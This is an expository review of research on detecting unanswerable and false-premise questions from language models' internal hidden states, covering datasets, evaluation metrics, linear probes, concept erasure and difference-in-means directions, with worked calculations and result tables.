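# Detecting unanswerable and false-premise questions from language model prompt representations

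## What makes a question unanswerable and how hidden states are read

A large language model continues text. An answer usually follows a question, so the model tends to write one even when the question has no answer. Researchers have long tested how question-answering systems handle unanswerable questions. More recently, some have examined the numbers a model computes as it processes a question, looking for a sign that it should not answer.

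The question "How many eyes does the sun have?" has a false premise. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, list it among the questions that trip up language models and cite a blog post in which GPT-3 replied that the sun has one eye. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether a model's internal state already represents a question as unanswerable when the model makes up an answer to it. If it does, the failure lies at least partly between the internal state and the output, and anyone with access to that state could in principle catch the bad answer before the model writes it.

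### Four grounds of unanswerability

A question is unanswerable if the right reply is to abstain, whether by declining, saying that the answer is unknown, or pointing out that the question has no answer. Questions can be unanswerable for quite different reasons.

The most studied reason a question is unanswerable is that the supplied passage lacks the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) quotes a paragraph on American conservation law that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has an answer, but the paragraph doesn't give it. The paragraph does contain a plausible wrong answer, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the right type of thing and appears only a few words away from the treaty.

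An ill-posed problem is a maths or code problem that has no determinate answer because it breaks a formal rule or omits something needed. Unlike a question about a passage, it is unanswerable on its own. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes one in which Samanta has 8 points more than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the solver must find the total for all three. If Eric has e points, Mark has 1.5e, Samanta has 1.5e + 8, and the total is 4e + 8. The problem doesn't give enough information to determine e, so the total could be 12 or 408.

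A known-unknown is a question that nobody can answer. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" The question is well formed, but no further document would settle it.

A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted. Hu and colleagues define these questions using triples of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes the triple (sun, has, eye), which is false. "Does the sun have eyes?" doesn't assume this, so it is not a false-premise question and can be answered with "no".

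Different grounds for unanswerability call for different replies. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Ernest Davis (2021) discusses this for questions about photographs. If the photograph does not show what the question asks about, the best reply is that one cannot tell. If someone asks for the color of a horse and there is no horse, the best reply denies the premise and, where possible, clears up the confusion behind it. A detector that does not distinguish between the grounds can therefore help a system decide when to withhold an answer, but not which reply to give instead.

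The grounds for calling a question unanswerable overlap, and authors divide them differently. Davis observes that nearly all the types of unanswerable question that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in their data are invalid premises. For example, one question asks what extinction led to the rainforest's decline, but the passage states that the extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread. Amayuelas and colleagues count false assumptions as a kind of known-unknown. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, argue that a question with a false presupposition is answerable, because one can respond by correcting the presupposition. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use only three grounds: the question omits information, the passage omits it, or nobody has it.

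Unanswerable questions differ from questions whose answers a particular model does not know. A question about a minor footballer's birth year is answerable, even if the model's training data never mentioned him. Davis retells an exchange attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in which A asks whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment, B has no idea, and A tells B to think harder. The President is certainly doing one or the other, but B knows that thinking will not reveal which. It is hard to say how B knows this.

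Whether a question is unanswerable depends on the question, or on the question and its passage, so the label is the same for every model. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. Suppose a system supplies two passages, one naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and one about an award, and neither gives his birth year. A model may still correctly answer 1969 from memory, but the question counts as unanswerable from the passages because they do not support that answer.

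Models can also get answerable questions wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes its answerable questions from datasets that can be answered using Wikipedia. On a small sample of these, GPT-4 got 42.64% right without consulting any sources. A classifier that flags GPT-4's errors would therefore disagree with one that flags unanswerable questions on more than half of the sample.

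Real gaps in a model's knowledge are hard to study because outsiders can seldom check what its training data contained. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by asking about invented animals, foods, medicines and countries. Such questions are certainly outside what the model has learned, but this is because they have no answer. A detector's success on them therefore does not show that it can detect when a model lacks knowledge about real things.

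### Where the test questions come from

To study the internal signal, researchers need hundreds of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the method used to produce the unanswerable ones gives them distinctive wording, a classifier can tell the two sets apart by that wording rather than by whether the questions can be answered.

Four datasets pair questions with passages. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers saw real answerable questions for inspiration, which encouraged them to write in a similar style. Of 100 new questions checked by hand, 7 were answerable.

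Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia article. Slobodkin and colleagues made their unanswerable items by pairing a query with a paragraph from its article that annotators had not marked as the answer, choosing the one closest in meaning to the query. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) notes that by then language models had passed human scores on the deliberately written questions in SQuAD 2.0, while naturally occurring ones remained difficult.

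MuSiQue contains questions that take several steps to answer, such as who succeeded the first President of Namibia. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, made an unanswerable version of each question by picking one step and making sure that none of the supplied paragraphs contained its answer. The wording of the question stays the same, so it cannot reveal the label. One of the authors judged 50 items and agreed with the label on 45.

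*RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) does more to prevent models from answering from memory. It uses 17,954 commissioned documents about invented people, places and events. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of each document, and about 20% of their questions had no answer in the full text.

UMWP is one of two datasets of ill-posed maths problems. To build it, Sun and colleagues had annotators edit 2,600 school word problems to make them unanswerable, and kept an edited problem only if three volunteers all agreed that it was unanswerable. About half of the resulting problems contain a vague quantity ("some emails"), and about a third lack a necessary fact. The rest have unrealistic conditions, ask about an object the problem never mentions, or contain no question.

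SUM, introduced in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), applies the same five recipes to competition problems, using OpenAI's o3-mini to edit them. In one problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, for example, the edit replaced that range with "some positive integers". Two of the authors reviewed a random sample and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, so roughly one training item in eight has a wrong label. They verified the 246 test problems by hand.

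The SelfAware and KUQ datasets cover known-unknowns. Yin and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate questions for SelfAware from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. For KUQ, Amayuelas and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions in assigned categories and explain why the answers are unknown, which yielded 3,437 questions. The categories include ambiguous questions and false assumptions as well as future events and unsolved problems, so only part of KUQ consists of known-unknowns. Kamiński and colleagues use only its future, unsolved, controversial and counterfactual questions. In both datasets, the answerable half comes from older trivia and reading-comprehension collections and is matched to the unanswerable half by similarity of meaning. Because the two halves have different authors, a classifier might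 learn to tell the authors apart.

FalseQA and CREPE deal with false premises. For FalseQA, Hu and colleagues had annotators write 2,365 false-premise questions and then change each as little as possible to make the premise true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" was changed to ask for one developed by Bill Gates. CREPE uses questions that people asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Yu and colleagues had annotators read the most upvoted comment under each question and judge whether it exposed a false presupposition, meaning something untrue that the asker took as shared background. About a quarter of the questions had one. These false presuppositions are subtler than the false premises in FalseQA. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, but power plants do not store it.

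### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to what was there before:

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ − 1, t) + u(ℓ, t)

Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The hidden state h(ℓ, t) is the value of this vector for token t after layer ℓ, and u(ℓ, t) is the update that layer ℓ adds.

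In most current models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state of an early word in a question contains nothing about how the question ends. Only the hidden state of the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to compute the first word of its reply. In a chat model, this token is usually part of the marker that opens the model's turn and is the same for every question. Any difference between two questions' hidden states at that position must therefore come from the text before it.

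As is now usual, Kamiński and colleagues run the model once over each prompt without generating text, and store the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer. Slobodkin and colleagues used the final layer's hidden state for the first generated token, which worked better than averaging over all the generated tokens.

The standard tool for reading such a vector is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. It computes

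p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by its own weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for unanswerable examples and low for answerable ones, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each question's hidden state lies along it.

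Researchers use a linear probe because it can do little more than read information that the model already encodes along a direction in its hidden states. A large network given the same hidden states might itself compute whether a question has an answer.

A probe can still mislead. It has thousands of weights, and Slobodkin and colleagues trained theirs on 800 examples per dataset. A linear probe with more weights than examples can nearly always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its scores on questions held out of training are informative. Kamiński and colleagues also train probes on shuffled labels, which should score at chance. Slobodkin and colleagues train one on the initial vectors, before any layer has mixed in context. They also caution that a hidden state can contain information that plays no part in what the model writes. Showing that the information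 does play a part requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

### How to score a detector

A probe outputs a score for each question. One can judge these scores by checking whether they rank the questions correctly, or by setting a threshold and counting the mistakes.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common unanswerable questions are. Chen and colleagues use a stricter variant that compares only items built from the same original example. They point out that pooling unrelated examples can inflate the score of a detector that picks up differences between topics but fails within each topic.

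F1 needs a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable, recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Yin and colleagues chose it for SelfAware because the two classes there differ so much in size. It has an awkward property, though. Take a rule that calls every question unanswerable, and let p now stand for the share of questions that are unanswerable. The rule misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p. Hence

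F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

This useless rule scores 0.667 on an evenly split test set. The formula gives the following values for the test sets of Slobodkin and colleagues and for SelfAware.

| Test set | Unanswerable | Answerable | F1 of calling everything unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 5,945 | 5,928 | 0.667 |
| Natural Questions | 7,719 | 3,489 | 0.816 |
| MuSiQue | 1,316 | 1,950 | 0.574 |
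| SelfAware | 1,032 | 2,337 | 0.469 |

An F1 of 0.75 would be a respectable result on SelfAware and worse than no detector at all on Natural Questions.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags and the share of answerable questions that it lets through. A detector that gives every question the same label scores 1 on one of these and 0 on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever the mix of questions.

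A second F1 in this literature measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. Rajpurkar and colleagues report it for SQuAD 2.0, where a system that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100. That is the percentage of unanswerable questions in their test set, since abstaining earns full marks on those and nothing on the rest.

### How often models answer anyway

Detecting unanswerable questions from hidden states is useful because models don't reliably abstain when told to. Chen and colleagues tested 12 open models from 7 families, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They instructed each model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and gave it 300 records with sufficient documents and 300 without. Depending on the model, it still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the records with insufficient documents. The models also refused up to 29.7%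 of the records with sufficient documents.

The two error rates are enough to calculate balanced accuracy and F1, with "unanswerable" as the class to detect. Five of the twelve show the spread.

| Model | Answers despite insufficient documents | Refuses despite sufficient documents | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
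| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Phi-4 does best on both measures, but its F1 of 0.673 is barely above the 0.667 that a model would get by refusing everything. The other eleven models score below 0.667. Size helps less than one might expect. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answers more of the insufficient records than the 14-billion-parameter version, but refuses far fewer of the sufficient ones.

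Some of the answers to insufficient records may have been true, recalled from training as in the *Parasite* case, but the count includes them as failures. These models are also fairly small by 2026 standards, but a frontier model had trouble too. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to judge directly whether the documents were sufficient, using matched pairs in which only one side had enough evidence. It scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5, and lost points partly because it often gave both sides of a pair the same verdict.

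## Classifiers trained on questions with a passage

In October 2023 Slobodkin and colleagues published the founding study of the unanswerability signal. They tested three open models trained to follow instructions: Google's Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), and Meta's OPT-IML (30 billion). All three are weak by today's standards, but later researchers have reused the study's test sets and classifier. Every question came with a passage from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions or MuSiQue. The researchers first examined the models' replies, then their hidden states.

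### Adding a hint to the prompt

The basic prompt told the model to answer the question from the passage. Slobodkin and colleagues counted a reply as abstention if it matched a list of phrases such as "unanswerable", "N/A" and "I don't know". They counted any other reply as an attempt to answer, right or wrong. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 scored an F1 of 5.7 out of 100 at detecting unanswerable questions with this prompt. Its F1 rose to 85.6 when they added a sentence telling it to reply "unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the passage.

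F1 alone does not reveal how many questions the model declined, but one can work this out from the study's other scores. With the hint, 73.3% of Flan-T5's replies on Natural Questions were exactly right, where abstention is the right reply to an unanswerable question. On the 3,489 answerable questions alone, 56.3% were exactly right. If r is the percentage of the 7,719 unanswerable questions that Flan-T5 declined, then

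11,208 × 73.3 = 3,489 × 56.3 + 7,719 × r

which gives r = 81%. For F1 to be 85.6, the model must also have declined about 18% of the answerable questions. The same calculation without the hint gives r = 3%. One added sentence therefore took Flan-T5 from answering nearly every unanswerable question to declining four in five.

The false refusals lower accuracy on answerable questions. Flan-T5 answered 65.5% of the answerable Natural Questions items exactly right without the hint and 56.3% with it. On SQuAD 2.0, the loss was under 2 points for both Flan models. Across all models and datasets, the hint lowered exact matches on answerable questions by an average of 7.1%.

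The wording of the hint strongly affects accuracy. In a trial on 400 SQuAD questions, half of them unanswerable, Flan-T5 got 85.0% exactly right when told to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not allow an answer, but 60.5% when told to reply "IDK" if it didn't know the answer. One possible reason is that the second instruction refers to the model's knowledge, and the model may have an answer, correct or not, that the passage lacks. Worked examples were a poor substitute for the instruction. On MuSiQue, Flan-T5 scored an F1 of 51.3 with two examples, one of them unanswerable, and without the instruction. It scored 74.2 with the instruction and two answerable examples. For OPT-IML on the same dataset, adding examples to the hint cut F1 from 54.1 to 27.5.

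These models can tell many of the answerable and unanswerable questions apart when the prompt includes the hint. The remaining experiments tested whether the difference is there without the hint.

### Looking at the runner-up replies

Beam search keeps the k most probable partial replies at each step, ends up with k complete ones, and returns the most probable. Slobodkin and colleagues went back to the prompt without the hint, set k to 3, 5 and 7, and searched all k replies for one of the abstention phrases. As k grew, they found such a reply for more of the unanswerable questions, though the top reply hardly changed.

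By itself this is weak evidence, because a long enough list of replies to any question will include an abstention. It matters only if abstentions turn up less often for answerable questions. The study tested this by replacing the top reply with "unanswerable" whenever an abstention appeared anywhere in the list, then measuring how much accuracy fell on answerable questions. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD with k = 7, exact matches fell only from 81.8% to 80.5%. The largest loss in the study was about 8 points, for OPT-IML. Abstentions therefore seldom displaced correct answers, so finding one among the lower-ranked replies does give some information about whether the question is answerable.

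### Training the probe

For each model and dataset, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They also trained a baseline probe on the same token's initial vector.

The table compares the study's F1 scores for the probes and the models' own replies with the F1 scores of a rule that labels every question unanswerable. Both probe columns are for prompts without the hint.

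| Dataset | Model | Reply, no hint | Reply, hint | Probe, last layer | Probe, initial vector | Call everything unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 40.1 | 66.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 39.4 | 66.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 48.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5 | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 23.0 | 81.6 |
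| Natural Questions | Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 42.2 | 81.6 |
| Natural Questions | OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 40.8 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-T5 | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 15.1 | 57.4 |
| MuSiQue | OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 45.6 | 57.4 |

Without the hint, the probe's F1 ranges from 75.5 to 90.4, far above that of the replies. On SQuAD, replies with the hint score slightly higher than the probe for all three models. On MuSiQue, where the model must combine several paragraphs to detect that a fact is missing, the probe scores 3 to 21 points higher than replies with the hint, and OPT-IML's replies with the hint score lower than labeling every question unanswerable would.

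Adding the hint changed the probe's F1 by about a point or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and lowered it in three of those eight. The exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where F1 rose from 75.5 to 84.9. These results give little support to Slobodkin and colleagues' claim that the hint also makes the hidden states easier to classify. I think the more interesting result is that the probe's F1 barely changed, even though the same hint raised the F1 of the replies by tens of points.

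The difference the probe detects is mostly present whether or not the prompt mentions abstention, but the hint changes whether the reply reflects that difference.

### How strong the scores really are

The probes beat the constant rule by 16 to 24 points on SQuAD and 18 to 21 on MuSiQue, but by only 4 to 6 on Natural Questions. Most questions in the Natural Questions test set are unanswerable, so the constant rule already scores well, and the probes' results look nearly as good as on SQuAD despite the smaller margin.

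The probe may still be good despite its small margin in F1, because very different probes can get the same F1 on such an unbalanced test set. Flan-T5's 86.1 could come from a probe that catches 76% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flags none of the answerable ones (balanced accuracy 0.88), or from one that catches all the unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 71% of the answerable ones (0.64). The probe's training data was evenly split, so a natural guess is that it errs equally often on both classes, which would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.82. The same assumption gives 0.90 on SQuAD and 0.81 on MuSiQue, so Natural Questions would be about as hard for the probe as MuSiQue, despite an F1 that is 9 points higher.

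The initial-vector baseline is too easy to beat. Its scores, from 15.1 to 48.4, are all below those of the constant rule, and on Natural Questions they are also below the 57.9 expected from flagging half the questions at random. Low scores are unsurprising because the initial vector identifies a single token and contains nothing from the question or the passage. Beating this baseline shows that the useful information comes from context, but the probe could still rely on telltale words in that context. Ruling that out would require a baseline that uses the words, such as a bag-of-words classifier.

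Later work has addressed the problem of class sizes. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) trained the same kind of classifier on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B as a baseline for their own method, which scores questions along a single direction. Their test sets contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepLiQA. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the classifier reached an average F1 of 86.5 for Llama and 87.8 for Gemma, taking the mean of the F1 for each class. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3. A linear classifier can therefore separate the two kinds of question within a dataset even when the classes are the same size.

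### Where the wrongly answered questions lie

Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the hidden states along the three directions in which they vary most, which they found using principal component analysis, a method that needs no labels. They colored each point by whether the question was answerable, unanswerable and correctly declined, or unanswerable but answered anyway. The answerable questions and the correctly declined ones formed separate groups, and the wrongly answered questions lay between them. The researchers interpret this middle position as a sign that the model is uncertain about these questions.

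Some of this grouping may only reflect how the model's replies begin, because the last layer determines the next word and questions that the model is about to decline should get similar openings. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, give some reason to take this explanation seriously. They made similar plots for three newer models, giving each question a document that contained the answer, one on a similar subject that did not, or one unrelated to the question. The unrelated documents moved the last prompt token's hidden state furthest from its position with no document, and the models abstained most often when it had moved far.

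Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, accounts for much of this. When given unrelated documents, the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B declined about 98% of TriviaQA questions, while the untuned version declined at most 19%. The untuned version's hidden states also moved far less. Even in the last layer, the hidden states for documents on a similar subject partly overlapped with those for documents that contained the answer. The most visible pattern in such plots may therefore reflect the coming refusal, or a large mismatch between question and passage, more than the absence of an answer.

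That cannot explain why the wrongly answered questions differ from the answerable ones, since the model answers both. Slobodkin and colleagues show this difference only in plots, but the probe scores roughly measure it. Without the hint, Flan-T5 answered all but about 3% of the unanswerable questions in the Natural Questions test set and about 4% of those in the MuSiQue test set. On MuSiQue the probe still scored 20 points above the constant rule, which it could not have done by recognizing refusals. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden state encodes a question's unanswerability while the model makes up an answer.

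### Erasing the signal

Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that the probe detects by removing that information and checking whether the replies changed.

They used linear concept erasure, which edits hidden states so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen label from them. Their version comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which proved that linear classifiers cannot recover the label if and only if every class has the same average vector. This is because a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. If the class averages are equal, the classifier's average outputs are equal too, and under the usual training losses it can do no better than give every example the same prediction.

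Many edits would make the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For two classes their formula reduces to

h′ = h − s(h)·d, where s(h) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

In this formula, d is the average unanswerable hidden state minus the average answerable one, μ is the average of all the hidden states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how their components vary together. The score s(h) measures how far h lies toward the unanswerable side, and the edit subtracts s(h)d from h. If the two classes are the same size, their averages are μ + d/2 and μ − d/2, with scores of 1/2 and −1/2, so the edit moves both averages to μ.

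Slobodkin and colleagues fitted this edit to Flan-UL2's last-layer hidden states on the SQuAD training questions, using the prompt without the hint. They applied it on the test set while the model generated the first token of each reply, using a beam size of three. The F1 of the model's own abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Judging from the exact-match scores, the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from about 33% to about 18%. Exact matches on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit harmed more than abstention.

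The result shows that the erased direction affects what the model writes. How much more it shows is open to doubt, because the edit was made to the last hidden state, which the model turns into next-token scores by little more than a matrix multiplication. Flan-UL2 was declining a third of the unanswerable questions, so its last layer must already have favored "unanswerable" on those. The direction d would include that preference, and removing it would reduce abstention even if the model had detected elsewhere that the question was unanswerable. Editing an earlier layer would better test whether the model uses an assessment of the question to choose its reply. The study also has no control that erases an unrelated direction, which would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the hidden state at all.

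After erasure, the model could still partly distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It declined 18% of unanswerable questions with an F1 of 31.2, which is possible only if it declined almost no answerable ones, about 1% at most. This may be partly because the edit covered only the first token and its guarantee is exact only for the examples used to fit it. Linear erasure itself is also limited, since nonlinear predictors may still recover an erased label and even a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. For instance, the score for "unanswerable" could have the same average in both classes but reach very high values only for some unanswerable questions, and the model would then decline just those.

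### Whether the first generated token reflects only the prompt

Later studies mostly read the hidden state before the reply starts. Lavi and colleagues, for example, use the chat-template tokens between the user's text and the reply. Slobodkin and colleagues describe theirs as the hidden state of the first generated token, which is ambiguous. It could be the state from which the model computes that token, in which case it depends only on the prompt, or the state at the next step, after the model has taken the token in as input. A probe on the later state could simply read the first word of the reply.

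Several details favor the earlier state. The study's conclusion refers to representations after the model encodes the question and before it decodes the answer. In the erasure experiment, an edit to the last layer can change the first token only if it acts on the state that produces that token. With the hint, Flan-T5's replies on SQuAD identified unanswerable questions with an F1 of 91.5, so a classifier that saw the first word of each reply should have done about as well. The baseline classifier on the initial vectors scored 40.0, which suggests that those vectors did not contain the chosen word.

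If this is right, the probe reads a prompt representation. OPT-IML processes prompt and reply as one sequence, so the state that produces the first token is the hidden state of the last prompt token. The two Flan models process the prompt in one component and generate the reply in another, so the state belongs to a start marker in the second component, but it still depends only on the prompt. In either design, the probe could run before the model generates any text.

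The choice of layer is a bigger limitation than the choice of token. The last layer feeds the output directly, so a probe there may detect which opening words are likely in the model's reply. The beam results suggest that "unanswerable" is often among them even when the model outputs a different reply. Such a probe would still be useful for catching bad answers, but it would not necessarily detect a representation of unanswerability separate from the model's candidate replies.

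### Moving the probe to another dataset

A probe that has learned only the quirks of one dataset should fail on others, so Slobodkin and colleagues tested each probe on the two datasets it wasn't trained on. F1 fell but stayed well above the initial-vector baseline, and they concluded that the probes had largely found an abstract property of the questions.

That comparison has the same weakness as its baseline. On Natural Questions, a probe carried over from SQuAD could beat the initial-vector scores by 30 points and still do worse than calling everything unanswerable. A probe may also rank the new questions well but have the wrong threshold for them. Lavi and colleagues found that their version of the classifier caught 30.2% fewer unanswerable questions on average when they moved it to a new dataset, but this figure doesn't separate poor ranking from a misplaced threshold. AUROC doesn't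 depend on a threshold, and by that measure the cross-dataset result has held up on current models. Kamiński and colleagues report 0.77 to 0.90 for probes moved between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in both directions and on all six models they tested.

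## A single direction computed from class averages

Slobodkin and colleagues get their probe's direction from training. A simpler method is to take the difference between the average hidden state of the unanswerable questions and that of the answerable ones. This difference-in-means direction is the same vector d that appears in the erasure formula above. Lavi and colleagues built a detector on it, released in September 2025 and presented at EACL in March 2026. The detector does slightly worse than a trained classifier on the dataset that supplied the averages but better on other datasets, though its advantage there is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

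### Computing and choosing the direction

Lavi and colleagues start with labeled questions, each with a passage and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacks the answer. They run the model on every prompt and store the hidden state at each layer ℓ and at each chat-template token t that follows the user's text. Every combination of layer and token gives one candidate direction:

v(ℓ, t) = mean of h(ℓ, t) over unanswerable questions − mean of h(ℓ, t) over answerable questions

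Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and several template tokens, so there are more than a hundred candidates.

They choose among the candidates by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. For each question in a separate validation set, they add the candidate at its own layer and token and let the model compute its next-token probabilities. They then read off q, the probability of "un", which is the first token of "unanswerable" in both of their models. The candidate's steering score is the average log-odds of that token:

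ψ(ℓ, t) = mean over validation questions of log(q / (1 − q))

The method selects the candidate with the highest ψ. For Llama, this candidate came from layer 16 at the last template token, regardless of which dataset was used to compute the averages. For Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, it came from layer 26 or 27.

To score a new question, they take its hidden state h at the winning layer and token and project it onto the direction:

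φ = h · v̂, where v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The detector flags a question as unanswerable if φ exceeds a threshold τ, chosen on the validation set to minimize (1 − TPR)² + FPR². TPR is the share of unanswerable questions flagged and FPR is the share of answerable questions flagged, so a perfect detector would score 0.

The method uses labels to compute the class averages and set the threshold, but not to choose among the candidate directions. It chooses by steering score, which increases equally whether a candidate makes the model decline an answerable validation question or an unanswerable one.

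### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. Two answerable questions have hidden states (0, 2) and (2, 0), and two unanswerable ones have (3, 6) and (5, 4). The class averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5), and subtracting the first from the second gives v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives v̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Question | Hidden state | Score φ | Score if the first number is 5 higher |
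|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Answerable | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Unanswerable | (3, 6) | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unanswerable | (5, 4) | 6.2 | 9.2 |

A threshold of 4 separates the classes. A new question with hidden state (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, so the detector flags it.

The last column shows how a threshold can fail on a new dataset even when the direction is good. Suppose the new passages are longer, and the extra length adds 5 to the first number of every hidden state, which raises every score by 3. The unanswerable questions still score higher than the answerable ones, so AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold of 4 now flags every question. Raising the threshold to about 7 would fix this without changing the direction.

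Steering has a similar effect. Adding v to the answerable question at (2, 0) moves it to (5, 4), where one of the unanswerable questions lies. Adding v raises every question's score by 5, so all of them look more unanswerable and their ranking stays the same.

### Results within and across datasets

Lavi and colleagues took 4,000 questions from each of SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, half of them unanswerable. For each dataset, they used 1,200 questions to compute the averages, 800 to choose the direction and threshold, and 2,000 for testing. They compared this method with a logistic regression classifier, which could train on the 2,000 questions not used for testing.

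When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction detected 83.6% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma, compared with 87% and 86.4% for the classifier. On datasets not used for training, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%.

The 7.4% makes the direction look better than it is, because it counts only the unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues give the full results for Llama in an appendix, including how many answerable questions the direction wrongly flagged. The table shows the share of each class flagged, first with the threshold from the original dataset and then with a threshold reset on validation questions from the new dataset.

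| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable flagged, old threshold | Answerable flagged, old threshold | Unanswerable flagged, reset | Answerable flagged, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 90.5% | 7.1% | 92.0% | 9.1% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | 84.7% | 32.9% | 78.7% | 23.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% | 0.4% | 78.1% | 13.0% |
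| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 37.0% | 0.1% | 91.0% | 9.3% |

With its old threshold, the SQuAD direction flags nearly every MuSiQue question, including nearly all the unanswerable ones. This raises the average catch rate but makes the detector almost useless on MuSiQue. The MuSiQue direction flags too few SQuAD questions and misses most of the unanswerable ones.

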